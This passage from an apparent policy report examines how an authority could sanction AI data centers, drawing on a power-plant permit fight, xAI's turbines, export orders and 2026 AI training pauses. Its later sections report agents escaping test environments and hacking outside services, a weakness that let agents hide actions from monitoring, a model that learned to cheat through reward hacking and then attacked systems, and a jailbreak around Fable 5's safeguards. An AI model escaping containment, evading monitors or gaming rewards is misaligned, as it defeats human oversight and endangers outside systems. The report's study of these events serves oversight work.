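Greenidge appealed and asked to pause the new review. Dinolfo denied the request in January 2025, as *Court denies Greenidge’s request to halt DEC permit review* (2025) reports, and an appeals court also denied a pause in February. The company may have had sound legal reasons for wanting its appeal decided first, but a pause would also have let it operate longer on the old terms.

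### What each side gained from the settlement

The state and the company settled on November 7, 2025, a week before hearings on the evidence were due to start. Greenidge agreed to cut its permitted emissions by 44% by 2030, and to a 25% reduction from its actual emissions, according to Rochester Beacon's *DEC signs agreement with Greenidge, ends legal battle* (2025). If the 44% applies to the limit in the old permit, the new limit is:

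582,525.5 × 0.56 ≈ 326,000 tons a year

Greenidge's 2022 offer would have lowered its limit to about 350,000 tons by the end of 2025. After more than three years of litigation, the state got a slightly deeper cut with a later deadline. If the 25% cut in actual emissions leads to the same limit as the 44% cut in permitted emissions, the plant had been emitting about 435,000 tons a year. More than half of the 44% cut would then be allowance that Greenidge wasn't using.

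Greenidge probably gained the most. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represented the plant's opponents, said in its statement *Governor Hochul Abandons NY Climate Law and Communities in Back-Room Deal* that Greenidge could expect a new permit and at least five more years of operation. The state got enforceable emission limits, and Greenidge dropped its appeal. The court closed the appeal in February 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*, so Dinolfo's ruling on the state's power to refuse permits still stands.

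The opponents had also wanted that ruling, but they lost their chance at a hearing and the plant stayed open. WRVO (2025) reported that the agreement did not specify how Greenidge would cut its emissions and that environmental groups planned to challenge it in court. It is unclear whether the state has issued the final permit.

### xAI's turbines at Memphis and Southaven

xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines at its first data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, said the turbines had no permits. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

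For its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi does not require an air permit for mobile generators that run for less than a year, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator wrote to xAI that the turbines could count as mobile because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, DeSoto County News reported.

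xAI began operating 18 turbines that summer. By April 2026 it had at least 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, more than four times Greenidge's. In July Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported a count of 59 from regulators' emails. The total had reached 69 by October, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The same report says that xAI got a five-month extension of the one-year limit because the turbines for which it did have permits were late.

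The NAACP sued on April 14, 2026, under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private citizens enforce the law. It asked the court to stop the turbines, order better pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, a figure reported in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). It said the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, and later put the figure for the larger plant above 5,000 tons. These are the plaintiffs' estimates of potential emissions, and no one seems to have measured actual emissions. Residents filed a separate class action over the noise.

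### The legal arguments

xAI's main defense was that mobile turbines don't need the permits. It also argued that the NAACP was interfering with decisions that Congress had left to regulators, according to MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). There is something to this, since a company should normally be able to rely on a written answer from its regulator, and xAI had the state's letter before it installed most of the turbines.

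xAI's opponents replied that a turbine on a parked trailer is stationary. The federal definition covers turbines that are not "self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing" their function. Each of the company's turbines weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Federal officials were inconsistent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. But in June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off the turbines would threaten national security because xAI's technology supports military operations, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026)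 reports. The EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, then backed the request, according to Kanu and Wittenberg's *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (2026).

Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. On October 19 she held that the government could not end a citizen's suit on its own authority. On October 30 she rejected xAI's motion, in which the company also argued that the NAACP lacked standing and that such suits are unconstitutional. She held that the turbines were not mobile under Mississippi's federally approved air rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

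That ruling badly weakened xAI's main defense, but it imposed no penalty and stopped no turbines. In May the NAACP had asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have halted the turbines during the case, and Brown had not yet ruled on the request. On November 30 the federal government asked her for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

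### Why operators benefit from delay

Greenidge ran for three years and four months between the refusal and the settlement. In 2024 a Sierra Club official complained that the plant "continues to operate, profit, and pollute" while it used the appeals process, as quoted in Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation’s Air Permit*. The same delay would be worth far more to the owner of the example facility, where each idle day would waste about $22 million of capacity:

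1,226 days × $22 million ≈ $27 billion

By then the chips would also be two-thirds of the way through their five-year life, so closing the facility would prevent much less computing, even if the authority won every appeal.

The department also caused some of the delay. It took more than 21 months to make its refusal final after Greenidge asked for a hearing, and then lost in court because it had skipped a step. An authority that wants short appeals should set deadlines for its own decisions and publish its standards before it applies them.

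xAI's opponents had a different problem, because they were asking a judge to switch off equipment that a working business relied on. The Justice Department's claim about military operations would have been much harder to make about turbines that had never run. The Trump administration might have supported xAI anyway, since it opposes most limits on AI companies. But each new turbine made closing the plant more disruptive.

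The penalties were probably too small to make waiting for a permit worthwhile. At $124,400 a day, a full year of violations would cost about $45 million, roughly as much as two idle days cost the example facility. If the court counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation, the penalty would rise to about $8.6 million a day, still less than half the $22 million cost of an idle day.

A compute law should therefore require a license before an operator turns on the first chips, and it should count all the computing capacity at a site, however it is installed. Data centers can also be built in containers that trucks can move, so an exemption for mobile or temporary equipment could let a large site avoid licensing. The authority also could not rely on the local utility to refuse a connection, because an operator could generate its own power, as xAI did.

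### What should happen during an appeal

A stay suspends a decision while a court reviews it. New York's renewal rule works much like an automatic stay, at least until the deadline for going to court. The best argument for an automatic stay is that agencies make mistakes. Dinolfo annulled the final refusal of Greenidge's permit 190 days after the department issued it. A similar mistake that closed the example facility for that long would waste about $4.2 billion of capacity. But an automatic stay also gives operators a reason to bring hopeless appeals, and it leaves any danger in place during the review.

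Without an automatic stay, the operator has to close unless it can persuade a court to suspend the decision, usually by showing that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer serious harm. The Maine Legislature's *§10002. Expiration* is closer to this approach, because it extends an old license only until the agency's final decision. Immediate closure makes sense when the harm from continued operation would be irreversible, as with the theft of model weights. But a judge who must choose between closing a very large site and letting it run without limits may well let it run.

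Letting a site keep running under interim limits avoids that choice. New York could have sought to hold Greenidge to the cuts it had offered in 2022 while the appeals went on, but the old permit stayed in force with its old limit. In Mississippi, the judge could have frozen the number of turbines in May, when xAI had 46, according to Gizmodo. That would have slowed the plant's growth without taking away power the data center was already using.

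At the example facility, an order requiring a second person's approval before model weights are copied should take effect at once, even if the operator appeals. Following the order would burden the operator very little, so a court would have little reason to suspend it. The authority could also bar expansion while letting the rest of the site run.

Even under mild interim limits, the operator would still have a reason to drag out the case. The law could reduce that incentive by making an operator that loses its appeal hand over the profit it earned in the meantime, about $1.5 billion a year at the example facility. An operator with a weak case would then gain much less from waiting, while one with a strong case could still afford to appeal. The authority would need clear legal power to do any of this, because a rule like New York's extends the old license on its old terms.

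## Two export-control orders: chip factories in 2025 and Anthropic's models in 2026

Greenidge stayed open because New York extends an old permit while the operator contests the refusal of a new one. Companies that need permission under American export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go to foreigners, have no such protection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including section 558(c) and the ordinary rules on court review. The department can therefore decide how much warning to give. It gave three chipmakers with factories in China about four months' warning in 2025, and it gave Anthropic no warning in June 2026.

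### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licenses to ship advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The rule threatened the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, which make many of their memory chips there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave them a waiver and extended it in 2023 through its list of "validated end-users", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Suppliers could ship approved equipment to a factory on the list without applying for a license each time. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had similar permission for its factory in Nanjing.

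On August 29, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would remove the South Korean companies' factories from the list. Its rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), set an effective date of December 31, 120 days after formal publication. The rule did not cover TSMC, but the company said a few days later that its authorization would end on the same date.

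BIS called the authorizations a loophole because they gave a few foreign companies a privilege that American-owned factories lacked. It did not accuse the foreign-owned factories of breaking any condition. The government had changed its policy, so the factories, like Greenidge, had nothing to correct.

Samsung's Xi'an complex makes roughly 35–40% of the company's NAND, the memory used for storage, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Pulls Chip-Tool Waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix in China*. SK Hynix had agreed to pay $9 billion for Intel's NAND business, including a factory in Dalian that was also on the list, and had completed the purchase only that March. BIS said it would approve the licenses needed to keep existing plants running but did not intend to allow expansion or upgrades. This restriction resembles the growth cap on Wells Fargo, but it could do more damage over time because a memory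 factory that can't upgrade eventually makes products that few customers want.

BIS expected the change to produce 1,000 more license applications a year. It estimated that the paperwork would take 495 hours, or about half an hour per application. The estimate doesn't include the cost of waiting for an answer while a production line is short of parts.

The four months before the rule took effect left time to bargain. South Korea was negotiating a trade deal with the United States, and American officials reportedly offered a compromise under which each company would get yearly approval for a specified list of equipment and parts. By the first days of 2026, all three chipmakers reportedly had approvals for the year. Their factories kept running, but the companies now had to apply every year for permission that previously had no end date. It is unclear whether BIS had wanted this from the start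 or settled for it under pressure from an ally.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required the company to get a license "until further notice" before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

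The order left Americans free to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

The company's technical staff then met with officials almost every day. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle quickly because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, with a valuation above $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

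On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations. The list had more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

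He withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed.

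Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists broader promises. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company would give officials early access to test the models and their safeguards before release. It would also set aside computing capacity for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier work with the government, so not all of it resulted from the order.

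### What the two sides said about the danger

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

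Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor software flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

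These are the company's own tests, and it had a lot of money at stake. But other evidence also makes the government's case look weak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking officials to lift the restrictions. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If the danger came from these abilities, it is hard to see why only one company's models needed a license.

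Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, as the office that makes such assessments. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's evaluation might resolve the conflict between these accounts, but the department gave Anthropic no such document with the order.

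Politics may have played a part. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. But officials lifted the order within three weeks, which would be surprising if they had mainly wanted to punish the company. Semafor reports a separate concern, that a partner with access to Mythos was too close to China.

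The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the change made the product slightly worse for users and added very little safety.

### Whether using a model is an export

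Commerce may not have had the power to issue the order. Export controls cover the transfer of technology, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never treated access to an AI model as an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks model weights fit the rules most easily, but Anthropic's ordinary users never receive the weights, which stay on its servers. He adds that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That would justify controlling those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would be reasonable only if Anthropic's filters could not block them.

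Three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model to a compiled program, the form of software that a computer runs. Giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled programmer could partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training its own model on them. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this.

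The order also went well beyond one of the rules Lutnick cited. That rule concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but his letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any ruling.

Anthropic's position was in some ways stronger than ABC's, since the statute itself was in doubt, but it complied and negotiated instead of suing. It had its models back in less than three weeks, while ABC sued in August and waited until late November for an injunction. Most companies that lose money every day under an order will make the same choice as Anthropic, so courts may seldom decide whether a sudden order is lawful. A compute law should therefore define clearly which activities the authority can stop.

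### What the shutdown cost customers

Nobody appears to have measured the effect on customers. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but they had access for only three days and could go back to the company's older models. Cyber defenders lost a tool that was better than the alternatives. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

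The order would probably have cost much more a year later, after customers had built products around the model. Closing the data centers would also have cost more, because Anthropic's computers could still do other work while Fable 5 was unavailable. Closing the example facility for 18 days would have wasted about $400 million of capacity.

The effect on other developers may have mattered more. A presidential order of June 2 had set up a voluntary system in which companies could show their models to the government before release. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with officials. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route, so developers could reasonably conclude that they were under pressure to take part.

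### How much warning to give

A committee with members from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments decided to take the chip factories off the list. Kessler testified that letters like the one to Anthropic don't need the other departments' approval. This makes the letters fast, but it also lets one department shut down a product on evidence that nobody else has checked.

Lutnick's order had no end date, so Anthropic had to negotiate an end to it. A compute authority could instead let one official issue an emergency order that expires after 14 days unless a board confirms it and gives the operator written reasons. If the official closed the whole example facility by mistake, the error would cost at most about $310 million before the order lapsed.

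Giving notice also creates a risk. A factory that knows it will lose access to equipment in 120 days can stockpile it before then. An operator with the same warning could finish training a dangerous model or copy its weights to another site. The authority should stop the dangerous activity at once and give long notice only to customers, who need time to move their work elsewhere.

Anthropic's shutdown also shows that an order with a narrow scope can lead to a complete shutdown. The authority could avoid this by requiring, as a license condition, that operators be able to cut off one customer or one kind of work without stopping the rest. The example facility's operator should be able to do this for its 201 direct customers, because it bills them. It would be much harder for the millions of people who might use the AI developer's products, since only the developer would have their details.

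### Permission that runs out

The one-year approvals for the chip factories work as a sanction even though BIS revokes nothing. To end a permanent license, an authority has to open a case and prove a breach. A one-year license expires unless the authority renews it, and the operator has to show why it should be renewed.

A short license would be weaker than it looks under ordinary American law, because section 558(c) has a renewal rule much like New York's. Export approvals are exempt from that rule and can lapse. A compute law would need its own exemption, but it shouldn't let officials close a site by failing to act on a renewal application. The law could extend the old license whenever the authority misses its deadline, and end it immediately when the authority refuses renewal for stated reasons.

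Short terms also make a site harder to finance. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the authority will refuse to renew the example facility's license. Over the five-year life of the chips, the chance of at least one refusal is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

Lenders would want a higher interest rate to cover that risk. One extra percentage point on the $22 billion of debt would cost $220 million a year, about a seventh of the operator's $1.5 billion margin. Careful operators would pay this as well as careless ones, unless the authority had published clear renewal tests that lenders could check for themselves.

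Every renewal would also give officials another chance to ask for favors, as ABC feared they would with its television licenses. The danger is greater with a one-year term than with an eight-year one. A better system would license the building and its ordinary business for several years and require frequent renewal only for the riskiest work, such as training the most advanced models. Officials could then refuse that renewal without cutting off service to the 200 smaller customers.

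### Licenses built into chips

An operator can ignore an expired license, or keep running while it argues in court, as xAI did with its turbines. Some researchers have proposed chips that would enforce the expiry themselves. In 2024, James Petrie described one such design, called offline licensing because the chip would not need an internet connection.

The manufacturer would give each chip a unique identity and a built-in way to recognize the authority's digital signature. To renew its allowance, the chip would produce a random number, which the operator would send to the authority. The authority would reply with a signed message containing that number, the chip's identity and a new allowance, such as an amount of computation. The chip would check the signature, count down the allowance as it worked, and stop or slow down when it ran out. Because the random number changes each time, the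 operator could not reuse an old message.

Much of the technology exists. Leading AI chips already check that their firmware, the software that controls the hardware, carries the manufacturer's signature. Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a digital license. But no maker of leading AI chips appears to sell one that needs a government's continuing approval to run. It is also unknown how well the design would resist tampering by an owner with physical access to the chips and billions of dollars at stake.

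Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued publicly in August 2025 against building kill switches into its products, because hackers could exploit them. Nvidia also had sales to protect, since Chinese regulators had just summoned it over alleged backdoors in one of its chips. But the security objection is serious. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could license chips without limit, and anyone who disabled the system that issues licenses could eventually stop every chip that depended on it. Requiring signatures from several separate offices would make a stolen key less useful, but it would also give attackers more offices to disrupt.

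The length of each license involves a similar compromise. If licenses last 30 days and chips renew them after 15, the issuing system could fail for up to 15 days without stopping any chips, but a site could run for up to 30 days after the authority refused to renew. One-day licenses would let the authority stop a site almost at once, but a failure of the issuing system lasting more than a day would stop every licensed site. Five sites like the example facility would together waste about $110 million a day.

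Like a growth cap, chip licenses would not stop the theft of model weights, which a thief could run on other chips. They would also add little where inspectors can reach the building and cut the power. They would be most useful against an operator that moves its chips somewhere the authority can't find or can't enter. The authority would have to decide whether to use them long before any dispute, because the necessary protections would be difficult to add to chips already in use.

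## Restricting part of a facility's work: the training pauses of 2026

A chip stops all work when its license expires, but an authority will often want to stop only one activity, such as training, while customers keep their service. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own work in this way several times in 2026. They set their own terms, and outsiders could check very little, but the pauses are probably the best evidence so far of which parts of a developer's work can stop while the rest continues.

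### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser) broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way to execute code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains.

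OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns to repeat whatever scored well. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI mentioned no interruption for customers in its announcement.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Under the new requirements, if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about a model is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

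Outsiders could not check the dates. Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, reported that OpenAI did not reply when asked when the two weeks had begun. The government may have known little more. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said only that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay its next major model, Astra.

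### The September pause and its end

On September 20 an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a trained model.

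Before ending the pause, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defenses to find weaknesses. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

The pause ended on October 1, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's count of 11 days, which seems to start when it stopped the first run, so the wider pause was probably a little shorter. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI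 repaired the flaws and barred internet access before resuming training.

OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed that it met the two conditions it had set itself. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the owner needed the NRC's approval to restart the plant.

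### Anthropic's narrower pauses

In mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practices) for several weeks. The statements are compatible because Anthropic had paused some of the tasks and not the models, but the pause may already have been under way when it made the first statement.

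Other training apparently continued. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to detect escape attempts by models. Most of the paused work had resumed by August 31, though some environments still needed a manual review and others a better classifier. METR was due to review the incidents that had prompted these changes, but that review would not in itself check the pause.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It also admitted that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A regulator that relied on the company's own certification that an environment was safe would have made the same mistakes.

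Another pause more closely resembles the example facility's breach. Anthropic delayed pre-training a new model, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data, for more than a month because it first wanted better protection against theft of its model weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026). A company has more reason to be accurate in a stock market filing than in a blog post, because investors can sue over false statements, but nobody inspects the servers to check. Anthropic also warned in the filing that pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead. Those risks give any company pausing alone a reason to stop as little as possible.

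On November 30, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A release pause limits what a developer sells, but the data centers can keep training models during the pause.

*Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a LessWrong post written before the September pause, observes that neither company had fully paused and each had stopped the parts of its work it could not trust. A good operating restriction would do much the same, but the authority would decide which parts to stop and when they could restart.

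### Seven restrictions an authority could order

| Restriction | What inspectors measure | Who can verify it | Main cost | Breach it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion | New buildings, power connections and chip deliveries | Inspectors, helped by the utility and satellite images | Lost growth | Poor management that will take years to reform |
| Power cap | Electricity from the grid and from generators on site | Utility and inspectors | Slower work for every customer | Running a larger site than the license allows |
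| Cap on active chips | Which chips have power, checked against an inventory | Inspectors on site | Revenue from the idle chips | Installing unlicensed chips |
| Maximum job size | How many chips work on one job, and for how long | Monitor with scheduling and network records | Delayed or canceled large training runs | Training a larger model than the license allows |
| Customer service but no training | The type of work on each group of chips | Monitor with records from the operator and the AI developer | Revenue from training | Unsafe training, or weak protection for new model weights |
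| No agents with outside network access | Traffic leaving the site, and attempts to get out | Monitor with network records and a testing team | Products that search the web or act in other systems | Agents that escape or attack outsiders |
| Exclusion of named customers | Customers' identities, accounts and payments | Operator and monitor | That customer's revenue | A violation by the customer |

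The restrictions that inspectors can check most easily are also the least precise. A ban on expansion, like the asset cap on Wells Fargo, leaves existing work alone. A power cap acts faster, but an authority could easily set it too high. The example facility's servers can draw 1,000 megawatts but average 710, so a cap of 800 megawatts would cut off some peaks and leave most work unchanged. To reduce average use by a fifth, the authority would have to set the cap at about 570 megawatts. Computing would fall by less than a fifth, because chips do more work per watt when they run somewhat below full speed.

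Switching chips off is more exact than capping a facility's power. Inspectors could disconnect whole racks, seal them and return to check the seals. This would be harder to evade, but the operator would still decide which customers lost capacity unless the order specified them.

A limit on job size targets the largest training runs and would do much less to slow research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work by Barnett which found that half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known AI models needed less computing power than eight H100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, so researchers eventually need big runs to find out which ones are worth using. The limit would therefore delay the use of new ideas more than their invention.

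Job size is also a poor guide to some dangers. In an experiment described in its August post, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that let it cheat to get a high score. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The danger came from the content of the tasks, which an inspector would not see by counting chips.

An authority can test a ban on outside network access by having people or agents try to get out, as OpenAI did in September. The ban could cost a lot, because many customers pay for agents precisely so that they can work in outside systems. Close monitoring is a cheaper alternative. OpenAI puts the overhead of its new system at roughly 20% of the inference computing that it monitors. Suppose half of the AI developer's 70% share of the example facility went to running agents. Monitoring them would take up:

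0.35 × 0.20 = 7% of capacity

That is worth about $700 million a year. It also relies on the monitor detecting an attack in time, whereas a closed connection blocks the attack unless the agent finds another way out.

Operators can refuse a named customer fairly easily, but the customer might return under another company's name, so the order would need identity checks to be effective. The order should also state the customer's breach, to guard against the kind of political pressure ABC described.

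### Why training can look like customer service

Pre-training is fairly easy to recognize because thousands of chips work on one job for weeks, constantly exchanging results over fast internal links, whereas serving customers involves many small jobs that rise and fall with demand over the day. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that a provider's billing records and basic usage data could probably show whether a customer was training a large model or running one, and how much computing it had used.

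Reinforcement learning makes this harder. The model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which takes the same kind of computation as answering a customer. A separate process grades the attempts and updates the model. On a power meter, chips generating attempts for training may look very much like chips generating answers for the public.

A developer can also try to hide training by dividing a run among small groups of chips, or by mixing it with ordinary requests so that the totals look normal. Heim and colleagues listed resistance to such evasion as an unsolved problem. They also thought that nobody could yet verify finer details, such as which data a model was learning from, without the customer's code and data. With more research, customers might be able to prove such details while keeping the data secret.

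Later research mostly proposes inspecting work inside the facility. Scher's paper lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research, though he warns that some are not ready to use. For chips that the operator has declared, he suggests reviewing training runs and their data, monitoring what models are being asked to do, and restricting the chips to approved models. This restriction would suit a ban on training especially well, because a model changed by training would no longer match the approved version. But a developer that fixed a fault in a model would also need a new approval before customers could use the corrected version.

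Scher also suggests having an AI system read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it breaks the rules, which would protect trade secrets. Someone would have to make sure that the system was given all the code and that nobody had tampered with it. As a precedent for on-site inspectors, he points to the NRC, which has stationed full-time inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978.

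An authority could simplify the job by requiring the operator to separate the two kinds of work physically. The operator would serve customers from one part of the building, using approved models and slow network links between groups of chips, and do all training in a separate hall that inspectors could switch off. This would waste some capacity, because the operator could no longer use idle customer-serving chips for training at night. The site would need to be built this way from the start, so the separation belongs in the license conditions rather than in an emergency order.

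### Reducing power in a controlled way

A regulator that orders a partial shutdown needs to know that the rest of the site will keep working. Some evidence comes from electricity grids, whose operators sometimes need large users to cut demand at short notice.

Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, covers users that could draw 75 megawatts or more, including large data centers. Those connecting to the main Texas grid after 2025 generally need equipment that lets the utility reduce their load during emergency blackouts. The grid operator can also have some large users switch to backup generators before blackouts begin. Switching to generators relieves the grid but may not reduce computing, so a compute authority would need to limit power from every source, including on-site turbines like xAI's.

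The law shows that a state can make remote disconnection a condition of service, but not that a data center can reduce its load without harming its customers. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al.) describes a 2025 field test in Phoenix that gives better evidence on this, though at a tiny scale. The test used a cluster of 256 AI chips in a commercial data center, running a mix of typical AI jobs. The jobs were labeled by how much slowing they could tolerate, and software slowed or paused the flexible ones when the grid was under strain. The cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours while the jobs stayed within agreed performance limits.

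The test came from the company that sells the software, and the example facility would have hundreds of thousands of chips. Three hours is also much shorter than any likely sanction, and a customer who can put off a job until the evening may not be able to put it off for a month. The software's method is still useful to a regulator because it reduced power by choosing among jobs instead of slowing all of them equally. An order could require the operator to pause the largest training run first, even if the operator considered it the most urgent work.

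### Two restrictions at the example facility

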